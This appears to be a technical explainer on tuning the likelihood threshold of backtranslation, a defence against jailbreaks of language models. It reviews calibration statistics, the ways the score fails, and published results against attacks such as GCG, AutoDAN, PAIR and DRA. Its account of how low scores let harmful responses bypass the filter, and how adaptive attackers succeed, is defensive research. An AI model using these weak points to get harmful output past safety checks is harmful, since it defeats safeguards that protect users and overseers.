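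To confirm a 3% limit at 95% confidence, the check in step 5 would have to include at least 99 new jailbroken cases, and the filter would have to release none of them. A 1% limit would require 299 cases, again with no releases. Three releases among 100 cases would match the 3% target, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

### Guarantees from conformal methods

Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. This statistical method uses the ranks of held-out scores and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the rule for filters that block unsafe actions. For n calibration scores and a tolerated error rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. A new case then falls below the threshold with probability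 at most δ. With 200 cases and δ at 3%, k is 6.

The rule also sets a minimum sample size. If k rounds down to 0, no threshold qualifies, so a tolerance of 2% needs at least 49 cases and a tolerance of 1% needs at least 99. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the undefended model had already resisted 4 of the 50 attacks, and backtranslation stopped about 43 of the rest. That is too few cases for the rule to provide a threshold at a 2% tolerance.

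The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a loss above the guaranteed level. In the example with 200 cases, the true loss at the chosen γ would usually be between 1% and 6%.

A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can use a stricter test. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) consider a missed attack usually worse than a blocked harmless request, so they fix a limit on missed attacks and then let through as much harmless traffic as that limit allows. Their method selects among written instructions for a language model that judges requests, because many commercial services return no continuous score. They consider threshold calibration well understood where such a score exists.

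The limit is enforced with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the highest miss rate compatible with an observed count at a chosen confidence. For the likelihood filter, the test starts with γ at the lowest jailbroken score and raises it one case at a time. With 200 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.5% for no misses, 2.4% for one and 3.1% for two. A limit of 3% therefore allows only one miss, and γ has to stop at the second-lowest score instead of the sixth-lowest. The extra certainty has a considerable drawback, because a lower γ prevents fewer wrongful refusals.

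Looser bounds make a limit even harder to meet. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also scans thresholds from the safest upwards and stops at the first failure, so it needs no correction for testing several thresholds. But its standard bound adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where δ is the accepted chance of error and n is the number of cases. For 200 cases and a 5% chance of error, this margin alone is 9.6 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a limit of 3%.

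The denominator of the error rate also matters. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, a likelihood filter could meet a 1% limit of this kind by releasing every response. The tolerance should therefore be a share of jailbroken cases alone. With that change, CORA's formula allows the same number of misses as the rank rule.

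*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares conformal thresholds with thresholds tuned in the ordinary way, though for detecting phishing emails instead of jailbreaks. The goal was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. When Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the scores, the ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of them, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8% but caught fewer malicious emails (87.5% instead of 93.8%). When BERT, a smaller model trained for the task, supplied the scores, the ordinary threshold flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and the conformal one 0.6%.

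The difference came mainly from how finely the models scored. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so its threshold could move only in large jumps, whereas BERT gave 1,176. A likelihood score averaged over 150 tokens is also close to continuous, so an ordinary threshold set on plenty of data would probably be close to the conformal one. The conformal rule would mainly add a stated error rate and a warning when the sample is too small.

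### When traffic or attacks change

All these guarantees require *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Real users often differ from the people who write test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak, mostly in a model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, the MTK detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. The small size of the calibration set did not explain the excess, since calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower rate.

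MT-Bench has the same weakness when used to calibrate the likelihood filter. Its 80 prompts would yield only a few refused guesses, and they are a poor guide to how often people ask about medicines, locks or crime novels. Logs from the service itself would be much better, provided someone removes the attacks first.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate close to 5% but revealed gaps in detection. With Llama-3 as the protected model, MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts but only 0.2% of prompts from SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a fixed template. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. Attacks from one family can evidently have such similar scores that a small change in the threshold determines whether MTK catches or misses nearly all of them.

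The likelihood filter works on different scores, but the same thing could happen if one attack consistently produces responses in an unusual style. A pooled loss of 3% could mean losing 3% of the attacks in every family, or all the attacks in one rare family. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each family. A cautious developer can calculate γ for each family and use the lowest value.

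Attackers also change their methods to get past the defence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, cites work in which deployed filters missed more attacks as the months passed. A guarantee based on last year's jailbreaks doesn't cover new ones, so γ needs regular checks even if the software stays the same.

Harmless users have no such incentive. As Bista and colleagues point out, changes in the attacks affect detection but not the rate of false alarms on legitimate inputs. A developer could therefore apply the rank rule to the harmless cases and limit wrongful refusals instead. This guarantee is harder for attackers to undermine, unless they corrupt the calibration data. However, some harmful guesses fit harmless responses very well, so a strict limit on wrongful refusals could push γ so high that the filter releases most of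 the attacks too.

### Moving a threshold to another model

A threshold of −2.0 has no fixed meaning across models, so panda-guard's default can filter differently on each one. There are at least three reasons for this.

Models differ in how much probability they assign to their own responses. If a model's responses typically have an average log-likelihood of −0.3 under the correct prompt, a guess can fit much worse than that prompt and still pass a threshold of −2.0. For a model that averages −1.8, the same threshold would discard many accurate guesses. The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, also affects this average, because responses written at a low temperature consist of likelier tokens.

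The score also depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models give the same response a total log-probability of −240, but one splits it into 150 tokens and the other into 110. The first model's score is −1.6 per token, which passes, while the second's is −2.18, which fails.

The scored length matters because the prompt usually has most influence on the opening of a response. Later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, even after a bad guess. For example, a mismatched guess might give an average of −4.0 over the first 50 tokens and −1.2 afterwards. The filter would discard this guess if it scored 150 tokens, where the average is −2.13, but keep it if it scored 600, where the average is −1.43. Scoring whole responses without changing the threshold may therefore keep many of the guesses that the filter should remove.

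AlignTree selects a separate threshold for each of its nine models, which makes sense here too. The tolerated loss can stay the same across models, at 3% for example, while γ is set for each model to produce that loss. Bista and colleagues recommend fixing every part of the scoring system before calibration, and collecting and scoring fresh examples after any change to the model or its instructions. They advise using at least 1,000 legitimate examples. In their tests, samples of 100 gave the target false-alarm rate on average, but the rate for an individual sample could exceed it.

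Before collecting that much data, a developer can quickly check an inherited threshold. The developer has the target model answer a few hundred plain, harmless requests, then scores each answer with its real request in place of the inferred prompt. Nearly all of these pairs should pass, because the real request is a perfect guess. The developer then shuffles the requests so that each answer is paired with the wrong one, and nearly all of the new pairs should fail. If −2.0 discards many of the correct pairs or keeps many of the shuffled ones, it is the wrong threshold for that model.

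## Errors in the score and how to spot them

The likelihood score is an average, so it does not show why it is low. A score of −2.2 may mean that the guess is wrong, or that the guess is right and a handful of opening tokens were very improbable. The two cases call for different decisions, but they look the same in a log that holds only the score. Saving the log-probability of every scored token, the response length, and whether the target model refused the guess helps to distinguish them.

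### Safety training penalises correct guesses

When a response is harmful and the guess is right, the inferred prompt is a plain harmful request of the kind that the target model refuses. The defence relies on this tendency to refuse, but it also lowers the score. The most probable opening is something like "I cannot", so the response's actual opening, perhaps "Sure, here is a plan", gets a very low probability.

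Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For each model, the two versions' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens of the answers than over the rest.

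In another measurement, closer to what the filter does, they computed the loss of Llama-2-7B-Chat at each token of 100 harmful answers, given the requests. The loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so this is the filter's calculation when the inferred prompt is correct, except that the filter scores an answer the target model wrote itself. The loss was substantially higher at the first few tokens.

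Suppose the model would normally refuse a harmful request, so the first five tokens of a harmful response have an average log-probability of −8 under the correct guess, while all later tokens average −0.6. Averaged over N = 150 tokens, the score is −0.85, and the guess passes a threshold of −2.0. At N = 20, the score is −2.45, and the guess fails. For any N below 27, the filter discards the correct guess and the defence releases the harmful response.

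Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training concentrates on the opening. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict the rest, so the later tokens provide little training signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds the signal strongest at early positions, and attributes this partly to the influence of early tokens on every later prediction.

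Lyu and colleagues also measured the probability that two base models assigned to each next token in harmful answers and in refusals. In both, it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Since these models had no safety training, part of the low start is unrelated to refusal and occurs because the opening of a response is harder to predict than the rest.

The low values can continue past the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard training and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing before it decides whether to answer, and the effect of training peaks around that decision instead of at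 the first token. Neither experiment used a likelihood filter, but both suggest that better safety training could make the filter discard more correct guesses.

In the logs, this error appears as a few very low values at the start, ordinary values afterwards, and a refusal as the second answer. If the software saves the model's most probable token at each position, the first saved token will often be "I" or "Sorry".

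The simplest remedy is to use a large N. A developer can also leave the first five or ten tokens out of the average, or limit how low any one token can score. With a limit of −4 per token, the correct guess in the example scores −1.45 at N = 20 and passes. Each of these changes requires a new threshold. Fine-tuning the target model also requires one, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the opening tokens' probabilities most.

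### Later tokens are easy to predict after a wrong guess

A large N causes a different error, because the later tokens of a response are easy to predict from the earlier ones. In the film example, the model assigns a low probability to the first mention of an actor after a request for a bank robbery plan, but a higher probability to the third.

Suppose that, under a wrong guess at the prompt, the first 15 tokens of the response have an average log-likelihood of −4 and the next 135 average −0.7. The score over all 150 tokens is −1.03, so the guess passes the filter and the defence wrongly refuses the user's request.

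In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) measured how much each token in a response depends on the instruction by comparing the token's log-probability with and without the instruction, over a large set of instructions and answers. The difference was at most 0.01 for about 22% of the tokens when GPT-2 did the scoring, and for about 28% with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their example is an answer that mentions a famous scientist called Albert. The next token is almost certainly "Einstein", whether the user asked for any famous scientist or for the person who proposed relativity.

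That experiment removes the instruction, whereas a bad guess replaces it with a misleading one. But text also becomes more predictable as it goes on. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tracked the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually fell as a model wrote, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. This suggests that a model can recover from a misleading start by relying on the text that follows it.

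Recent work also finds that influence within reasoning text is mostly local. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suppresses one unit of a model's reasoning at a time and measures the change in later units. The change exceeded a small threshold in more than 91% of pairs of neighbouring units, but in only 17% to 26% of pairs at least 11 units apart, depending on how the model was trained. However, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* that a single distant word can sometimes shift a prediction more than the words right before it.

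A developer can detect this error by plotting the running average of the log-probabilities. If the average starts well below the threshold and climbs steadily past it, the guess is passing because of the later tokens. The shuffled pairs described earlier provide a more general test. If many responses pass when paired with another user's request, N is probably too large for the threshold.

### The two errors pull N in opposite directions

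The table shows the scores for both examples at different scored lengths. The threshold is −2.0.

| N | Correct guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.45 (discarded) | −3.18 (discarded) |
| 30 | −1.83 (passes) | −2.35 (discarded) |
| 50 | −1.34 (passes) | −1.69 (passes) |
| 150 | −0.85 (passes) | −1.03 (passes) |
| 300 | −0.72 (passes) | −0.87 (passes) |

Only values of N from 27 to 38 give the right result for both guesses. If the low opening of the correct guess lasted eight tokens instead of five, that guess would need an N of at least 43, and no value would work for both. The scores also get closer as N grows. At N = 150 they are only 0.18 apart, so even a different threshold would leave very little margin for error. An implementation that scores the whole response, as panda-guard does, has even less margin on long answers.

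The opening tokens of the response are also less informative than they look, because they mostly reflect refusal. The score affects the outcome only when the target model refuses the inferred prompt, and in that case a compliant opening is improbable whether or not the guess is right. The tokens that best measure fit come a little later, before the model can predict the rest of the response from the text so far.

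In the example, skipping the first five tokens and scoring the next 30 gives −0.60 for the correct guess and −1.80 for the wrong one. The gap is more than six times as large as at N = 150, but both guesses now pass the threshold of −2.0, so it would have to rise to about −1.2. Wang and colleagues did not compare scored lengths. A developer who has saved the per-token values can test many combinations of starting point, length and threshold without running the model again, and should check the best one on new cases.

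### Boilerplate and the no-prompt correction

Some responses score well under almost any prompt. A model gives phrases like "There are several important factors to consider" a high probability because they are common, so a response made largely of boilerplate may pass even if the inferred prompt has little to do with it. An unusually worded response can fail even when the inferred prompt is right.

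*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. A model divides its probability among all possible wordings of an answer, including wordings that aren't among the options. In one question about what a person could use to submerge himself in water, the correct option was "Whirlpool bath", but the model put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which wasn't an option. Generic answers such as "I don't know" often get a high probability even when they are wrong.

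Their solution was to measure how much the question raises the probability of an answer, instead of how probable the answer is. For the likelihood filter, the corresponding calculation is

corrected score = score given the inferred prompt − score given a neutral prompt.

The target model scores the same response tokens both times. A corrected score of 0 means that the guess makes the response no easier to predict. Invented figures show how the correction can reverse a decision:

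| | Boilerplate response, wrong guess | Unusual response, correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Score given the guess | −0.90 | −2.20 |
| Score given a neutral prompt | −0.95 | −3.60 |
| Corrected score | 0.05 | 1.40 |

With the ordinary score and a threshold of −2.0, the filter keeps the wrong guess and discards the correct one. With the corrected score and a threshold such as 0.3, it does the opposite.

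Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a ratio for the same purpose in *From Quantity to Quality*. Their instruction-following difficulty score divides the loss on an answer given the instruction by the loss on the answer alone. A value above 1 means that the instruction made the answer harder to predict, and they discard such pairs as mismatched. In the table, the ratio would be about 0.95 for the boilerplate response and 0.61 for the unusual one. The ratio for the wrong guess is also below 1, so the filter would need a cut-off below 1 to reject it.

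The score was designed for choosing training data, where a high value below 1 is desirable because it marks an instruction the model still has to learn to follow. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also interprets a larger value as less benefit from the instruction. For the filter, a low value is better. Fu and colleagues divide perplexities instead of losses, so their numbers differ, but their ratio also equals 1 when the instruction makes no difference.

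The choice of neutral prompt affects the score. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates with no context at all "vary wildly", because its developers had not trained it to predict isolated fragments. They instead used a short phrase suited to the task, such as "because" for a question about causes. For a chat model, a sensible equivalent is a bland request such as "Please write a response", inside the usual chat template. An empty user message works poorly because the model may assign high probability to a reply pointing out that the message is empty.

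The correction does not always help. With the largest GPT-3 model, using it instead of the filter's average log-likelihood raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 43.8% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 77.2% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that a version with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets, and suggests that the benefit depends on the model's overall capability. These results come from choosing among answers to one question, so they do not show how well the correction would separate good guesses from bad ones.

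Subtracting the neutral score also can't improve a ranking of several guesses for the same response, because the neutral score is the same for all of them. It helps only when the filter compares scores from different responses with one threshold. The corrected score still measures how well a guess fits the response, unlike a likelihood ratio between harmful and harmless requests.

More seriously, the correction can magnify the penalty from safety training. In the first example, suppose the five opening tokens average −8 under the correct guess and −2 under the neutral prompt, while the later tokens average −0.6 under the correct guess and −0.9 under the neutral prompt. The corrected score is then only 0.09 at N = 150, and at N = 20 it is −1.28, which looks like a clear mismatch even though the guess is correct. Without the first five tokens, the score is 0.30 at either length. Anyone who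 uses the correction should therefore leave out the opening as well.

Fu and colleagues go further and average over only the tokens whose likelihood the instruction changes most, in either direction. This removes predictable tokens such as "Einstein", and it worked better than scoring every token for choosing training data. In the filter, however, the tokens that change most would often be those of the compliant opening, so a developer would again have to exclude that opening first.

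### Small changes in wording

Two inferred prompts with the same meaning can get different scores. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, an instruction asks for the average of four numbers. Replacing "average" with "mean" sharply lowered the instruction-following difficulty score.

Jiang and colleagues measured something similar with ordinary average log-probabilities. They removed one word at a time from a prompt and scored the original response again, across four models and three benchmarks. For each word whose removal changed the average by at least 0.1 per token, they asked the same model whether the response depended on it. The model labelled between 9.1% and 68.0% of these words irrelevant, depending on the model and benchmark. These labels could be wrong, but in a related test on single predictions, human annotators agreed that 87% of 150 words the model had labelled irrelevant were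 superfluous.

A shift of 0.1 can change the result only near the threshold of −2.0, though several such shifts can add up. If a guess scores between −2.2 and −1.8, two or three paraphrases of it are worth scoring too. If the scores fall on both sides of −2.0, the result depends on the wording, and the program should treat the case as undecided.

### Short responses, code and rare languages

Short responses have more variable scores because there are fewer tokens to average. Yang and colleagues found that, for text Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote itself, most of this variation disappeared within about ten tokens. The low scores at the opening affect longer responses too. In the first example, the correct guess would fail for any complete response of 26 tokens or fewer, even with N set to 150.

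Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning steps. The first token of each step tends to be improbable because the reasoning could go in several directions. An eight-token step that began "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41. Leaving out the first token raises the short step's average to −1.51, enough to pass a threshold of −2.0.

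Two corrections to the score were tested for choosing training data, and both improved the models trained on the selected text. One omits the first token of every step. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects the score, and subtracts that amount. First tokens probably distort the filter's score for a list of short items too, because every item is a new opening. If scores under the users' real requests rise with length, the developer can use a separate threshold for short responses, or omit the first token of every line in a list.

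Code tends to score too high instead. Lyu and colleagues use it as their main example of text that has very few plausible continuations after a long enough beginning, so it should score well even under a poor guess, although they did not test this on a filter. An unusually high pass rate for programming answers paired with shuffled requests would be a sign of this error. The no-prompt correction should help, because predictable syntax scores well under the neutral prompt too.

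For rare languages, the direction of the error is harder to predict. The model has seen less text in them, which should lower the score. But tokenisers often split their words into many pieces, and the last pieces of a word can be easy to predict from the first, which could raise it. An English guess also makes an answer in another language unlikely, even if the guess describes its content perfectly, so a developer can tell the inference model to write its guess in the language of the response. These effects are inferred from how the score works, and a developer can check them by scoring harmless answers in each language under their real requests.

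Encoded text is likely to score low throughout, because the guess may not mention the encoding and the characters may form unusual tokens, though this is also an inference. Safety training lowers the score only at the opening, so the two can be told apart, but a completely wrong guess produces much the same pattern as encoded text. The score is therefore of little use for encoded text, and the program should send the response to a check that can decode it.

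### Sampling temperature

Responses written at a higher sampling temperature get lower scores even under the correct prompt, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The expected log-probability of the token it chooses, always scored at temperature 1, depends on the temperature used for writing:

| Temperature when writing | Chance of the less likely token | Expected log-probability |
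|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | −0.13 |
| 1.0 | 10% | −0.33 |
| 2.0 | 25% | −0.65 |

The effect should be smaller for a model that rarely has more than one plausible next token. Yang and colleagues found that chat models had branching factors roughly two to five times lower than their base versions, and that changing the sampling settings usually affected the chat models' accuracy less. They measured accuracy rather than a filter's score, so the effect on the filter is again an inference.

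If scores shift across all topics after a change in settings, temperature is a likely cause. The program should log the temperature used to generate each response, score at a fixed temperature of 1, and use a new threshold when the generation temperature changes. panda-guard passes the target model's generation settings to the scoring function, so its users should check whether those settings change the scores.

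### Missing documents and earlier turns

A response may depend on material that the inferred prompt doesn't contain. If a user uploads a contract and asks for a summary, the inference model may correctly guess "Summarise this contract". The target model still can't predict the names, dates and sums in the summary without the contract, so the guess gets a low score. The same happens when an answer relies on an earlier turn in the conversation or on web search results.

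*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) defines a quantity that can measure this. It is the log-probability of a fixed response given its full context, minus the log-probability of the same response when part of that context is changed. For the filter, the change would be to remove the contract. If a 150-token summary has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token with the contract and −2.4 without it, the difference is 1.9 per token, or 285 in total. In that case, the guess fails the filter only because the contract is missing.

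More context can make a response harder to predict. Yang and colleagues found that longer prompts sometimes increased the branching factor, the number of plausible next tokens, for instance when they contained complicated prohibitions. In a test with a simulated agent, an unexpected message from its environment also increased the branching factor. An inferred prompt that omits such a message may explain the agent's response especially poorly, though the experiment did not test this directly.

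If the score is computed without the documents and earlier turns that the response drew on, the low values in the logs will cluster on names, numbers and quotations, often far into the response. The remedy is to include that context when computing the score. However, an attacker may have written some of it, and including it when the target model answers the inferred prompt could disguise the harmful request again. A reasonable compromise is to include the context only when scoring. The inferred prompt then has to make sense by itself, so the inference model should write "Summarise a tenancy contract" instead of "Summarise this".

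### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write reasoning before their visible answer, and some services hide this reasoning from users. The target models in Wang and colleagues' experiments did not write reasoning first. A developer using a reasoning model has to decide whether to include the reasoning when computing the score, and every option has a drawback.

If the program leaves the reasoning out, the visible answer appears where the model would normally start to reason, and this alone may make its first token extremely improbable. The low score looks like the penalty from safety training, but it also occurs when harmless answers are scored with their real requests. Some chat templates allow an empty reasoning passage, which should remove most of the problem at the start of the answer. Later tokens may still score low if the answer relies on conclusions found only in the reasoning.

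If the program puts the model's reasoning into the context, the answer becomes easy to predict whatever the inferred prompt is, because the reasoning usually restates the user's request and may even draft the answer. Most inferred prompts would then pass the filter, including wrong ones.

The program can also score the reasoning as part of the response. The first 150 tokens may then contain none of the answer, and the score will measure how well the guessed prompt explains the reasoning. The reasoning is probably quite predictable. On a set of exam questions, Yang and colleagues found that models trained to reason had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models at every length they compared.

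None of this measures how the filter performs on a reasoning model. The first option, an empty reasoning passage with a new threshold, seems the best starting point because the score still depends on the guess and the text the user will read. If harmless users' real requests often fail to pass, the filter isn't suitable for that model.

### A low score should not end the check

The filter releases every response with a low score, so anything that lowers the score can let a response skip the check. Safety training, missing context, an unfamiliar language and a high temperature can all lower the score of a correctly inferred prompt for a harmful response. Attackers have some influence over the form of a response, so a developer shouldn't assume that these low scores are always accidental.

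The opposite error, a score made too high by boilerplate or a large N, is less dangerous because at worst a harmless user gets a refusal.

A safer design treats a low score as inconclusive and sends the response to another safety check. For example, the target model might have refused the inferred prompts for 310 low-scoring responses, of which 300 are harmless and 10 are harmful. If the second check catches 70% of harmful responses and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, it would catch 7 harmful responses and wrongly refuse 30 harmless ones.

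| Action after a low score | Harmless responses refused | Harmful responses released |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 300 | 0 |
| Release all | 0 | 10 |
| Use a second check | 30 | 3 |

Even a mediocre second check can be useful here because it handles only a small part of the traffic. If the program computes the score only after a refusal, as described earlier, the second check examines only responses whose inferred prompts the target model refused.

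The second check should judge the response without relying on the inferred prompt, for example by asking a language model to rate how harmful the response is. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rate its own responses, the success rate against PAIR rose from 36% to 66%, while average quality fell only from 8.71 to 8.58. Llama-2 and Vicuna were poor judges of their own responses, so the rater may need to be a different model from the target.

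*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests another option for developers who can access a model's internal activity. Its method inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response, then reads the model's activity there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart from this reading as they got longer. The reading does not depend on how well a guessed prompt explains the response, so a low likelihood score should not affect it.

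In panda-guard, the change would be small because the program returns the response immediately after the guess fails the filter. A developer can replace that step with a call to the second check. The program also needs a rule for responses that the second check can't read, such as encoded text, because releasing them would recreate the original problem. Refusing them or sending them to human review is safer, and logging these cases separately would show how many harmless users the rule affects.

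## Testing the complete defence

Even with a well-chosen threshold, backtranslation can fail at other steps. The inference model may infer a prompt that is too bland, the target model may answer the inferred prompt, or the program may mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal. Developers therefore have to test all the steps together and count both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests.

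### The 2024 results

Wang and colleagues tested three target models from 2023: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B. They used the same 50 harmful requests as in the threshold experiment, with Vicuna-13B as the inference model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each final answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if the rating was 10. The table gives the defence success rate without and with backtranslation.

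| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% → 100% | 66% → 100% | 8% → 98% |
| AutoDAN | 64% → 98% | 40% → 98% | 4% → 96% |
| PAIR, run against the undefended model | 36% → 88% | 64% → 98% | 8% → 94% |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | 36% → 76% | 64% → 94% | 8% → 56% |

For one PAIR row, the attack refined its prompts against the undefended model, and the defence was then tested on the finished prompts. For the other, PAIR ran against the defended model and could use its output to keep revising prompts until one succeeded. On Vicuna-13B, this raised the number of successful attacks from 3 to 22 out of 50. Backtranslation therefore stopped 56% of attacks in the second test (95% interval about 42% to 69%), still far more than SmoothLLM (2%) or paraphrasing (4%).

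Even a low success rate per attempt could explain this result. PAIR ran 20 parallel conversations of up to three rounds, giving it as many as 60 attempts at each request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 60 would succeed about 45% of the time, close to the observed 44%. The attempts aren't really independent, because PAIR revises its prompts after failures, but the calculation shows how a defence that blocks almost every attempt can still fail against a persistent attacker.

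Wang and colleagues did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the full defence. Both attacks require the probability of a given output, which they note is hard to define for a system with several stages. The rates of 96% to 100% against these attacks therefore apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested PAP, a persuasion attack, with a stricter judge. The judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a success for the attacker. Backtranslation raised the share of attacks that GPT-3.5-turbo resisted from 8% to 70%, but a much simpler defence, which adds an example of a refusal to the prompt, raised it to 90%. The simpler defence also beat backtranslation on GPT-3.5-turbo under PAIR, but on Vicuna-13B it stopped only 12% of the PAIR attacks run against the defended model.

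### Quality, time and the inference model

GPT-4 also rated the quality of the answers to the 80 harmless MT-Bench prompts, again from 1 to 10.

| Target model | Filter | No defence | Backtranslation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | off | 8.71 | 8.60 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | on | 7.36 | 7.26 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna-13B | on | 6.80 | 6.34 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-13B | off | 6.80 | 6.11 | 0.69 |

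GPT-3.5-turbo lost less quality without the filter than Vicuna-13B did with it. If a wrongful refusal gets the lowest rating, as in the earlier estimate, GPT-3.5-turbo's loss of 0.11 is equivalent to wrongly refusing about one prompt in 80. The filter could have reduced that loss only slightly, so the need for it evidently varies by model.

The reason for the difference is unclear. GPT-3.5-turbo may have been more likely to answer a badly guessed request, or its ordinary answers may have contained fewer of the phrases that the program treats as refusals. There is no result for Llama-2 without the filter, so its small loss could be due to the filter or to the model. MT-Bench also isn't designed to test sensitive topics, so a model that loses almost nothing on it could still refuse many questions about locks or medicines.

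The running times were measured on Vicuna-13B using a single graphics card, with answers limited to 300 tokens. On harmless prompts, backtranslation roughly doubled the time, although stopping the second answer after 20 tokens removed most of the delay. SmoothLLM was slower, at 128.1 seconds per prompt, while paraphrasing took only 45.4 seconds, about 4 more than no defence. On GCG prompts, backtranslation raised the average from 53.8 to 78.2 seconds, or to 61.7 with the short second answer. Stopping early would save more time in a service that writes longer answers, because a full second answer would take longer but the first 20 tokens would not.

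Wang and colleagues also compared three inference models, with Vicuna-13B as the target.

| Inference model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 92% | 92% | 6.42 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98% | 94% | 96% | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 92% | 6.34 |

They concluded that the choice of model makes little difference and that a small, cheap one is good enough. The success rates differ by at most three requests out of 50, which fits that conclusion but doesn't rule out a moderate effect. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest quality and the lowest success rates against GCG and PAIR, which could be because it made milder guesses or could be due to chance.

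### A larger comparison in 2026

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, more recent test in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They disguised all 520 AdvBench requests with each of seven attacks and tried eight defences on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers. The table shows average defence success rates over the seven attacks for five of the defences.

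| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 12.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| RobustAligned | 62.3% | 47.4% |
| SelfEval | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' detector | 95.1% | 98.2% |

RobustAligned removes random parts of the prompt and checks the resulting output, while SelfEval asks the model whether its response is harmful. The detector that ranked first on both models measures how readily the model would call its response illegal and unethical. The comparison is independent of backtranslation's inventors, but it isn't neutral, because Zhao and colleagues designed and tuned the top-ranked detector themselves.

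SelfEval's results weaken the earlier argument that some models judge their own responses poorly, so a defence should rely on the target model's refusals instead. On Mistral-7B, self-assessment beat backtranslation by more than 18 points. It was also faster on Qwen2.5-7B, taking 1.30 times as long as no defence, compared with 2.19 times for backtranslation.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, backtranslation stopped 95.0% of AutoDAN attacks but only 66.9% of attacks by DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. On Mistral-7B, it stopped 59.4% of DRA attacks. Like most of the 2024 results, these figures come from prompts prepared without the defence in place, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

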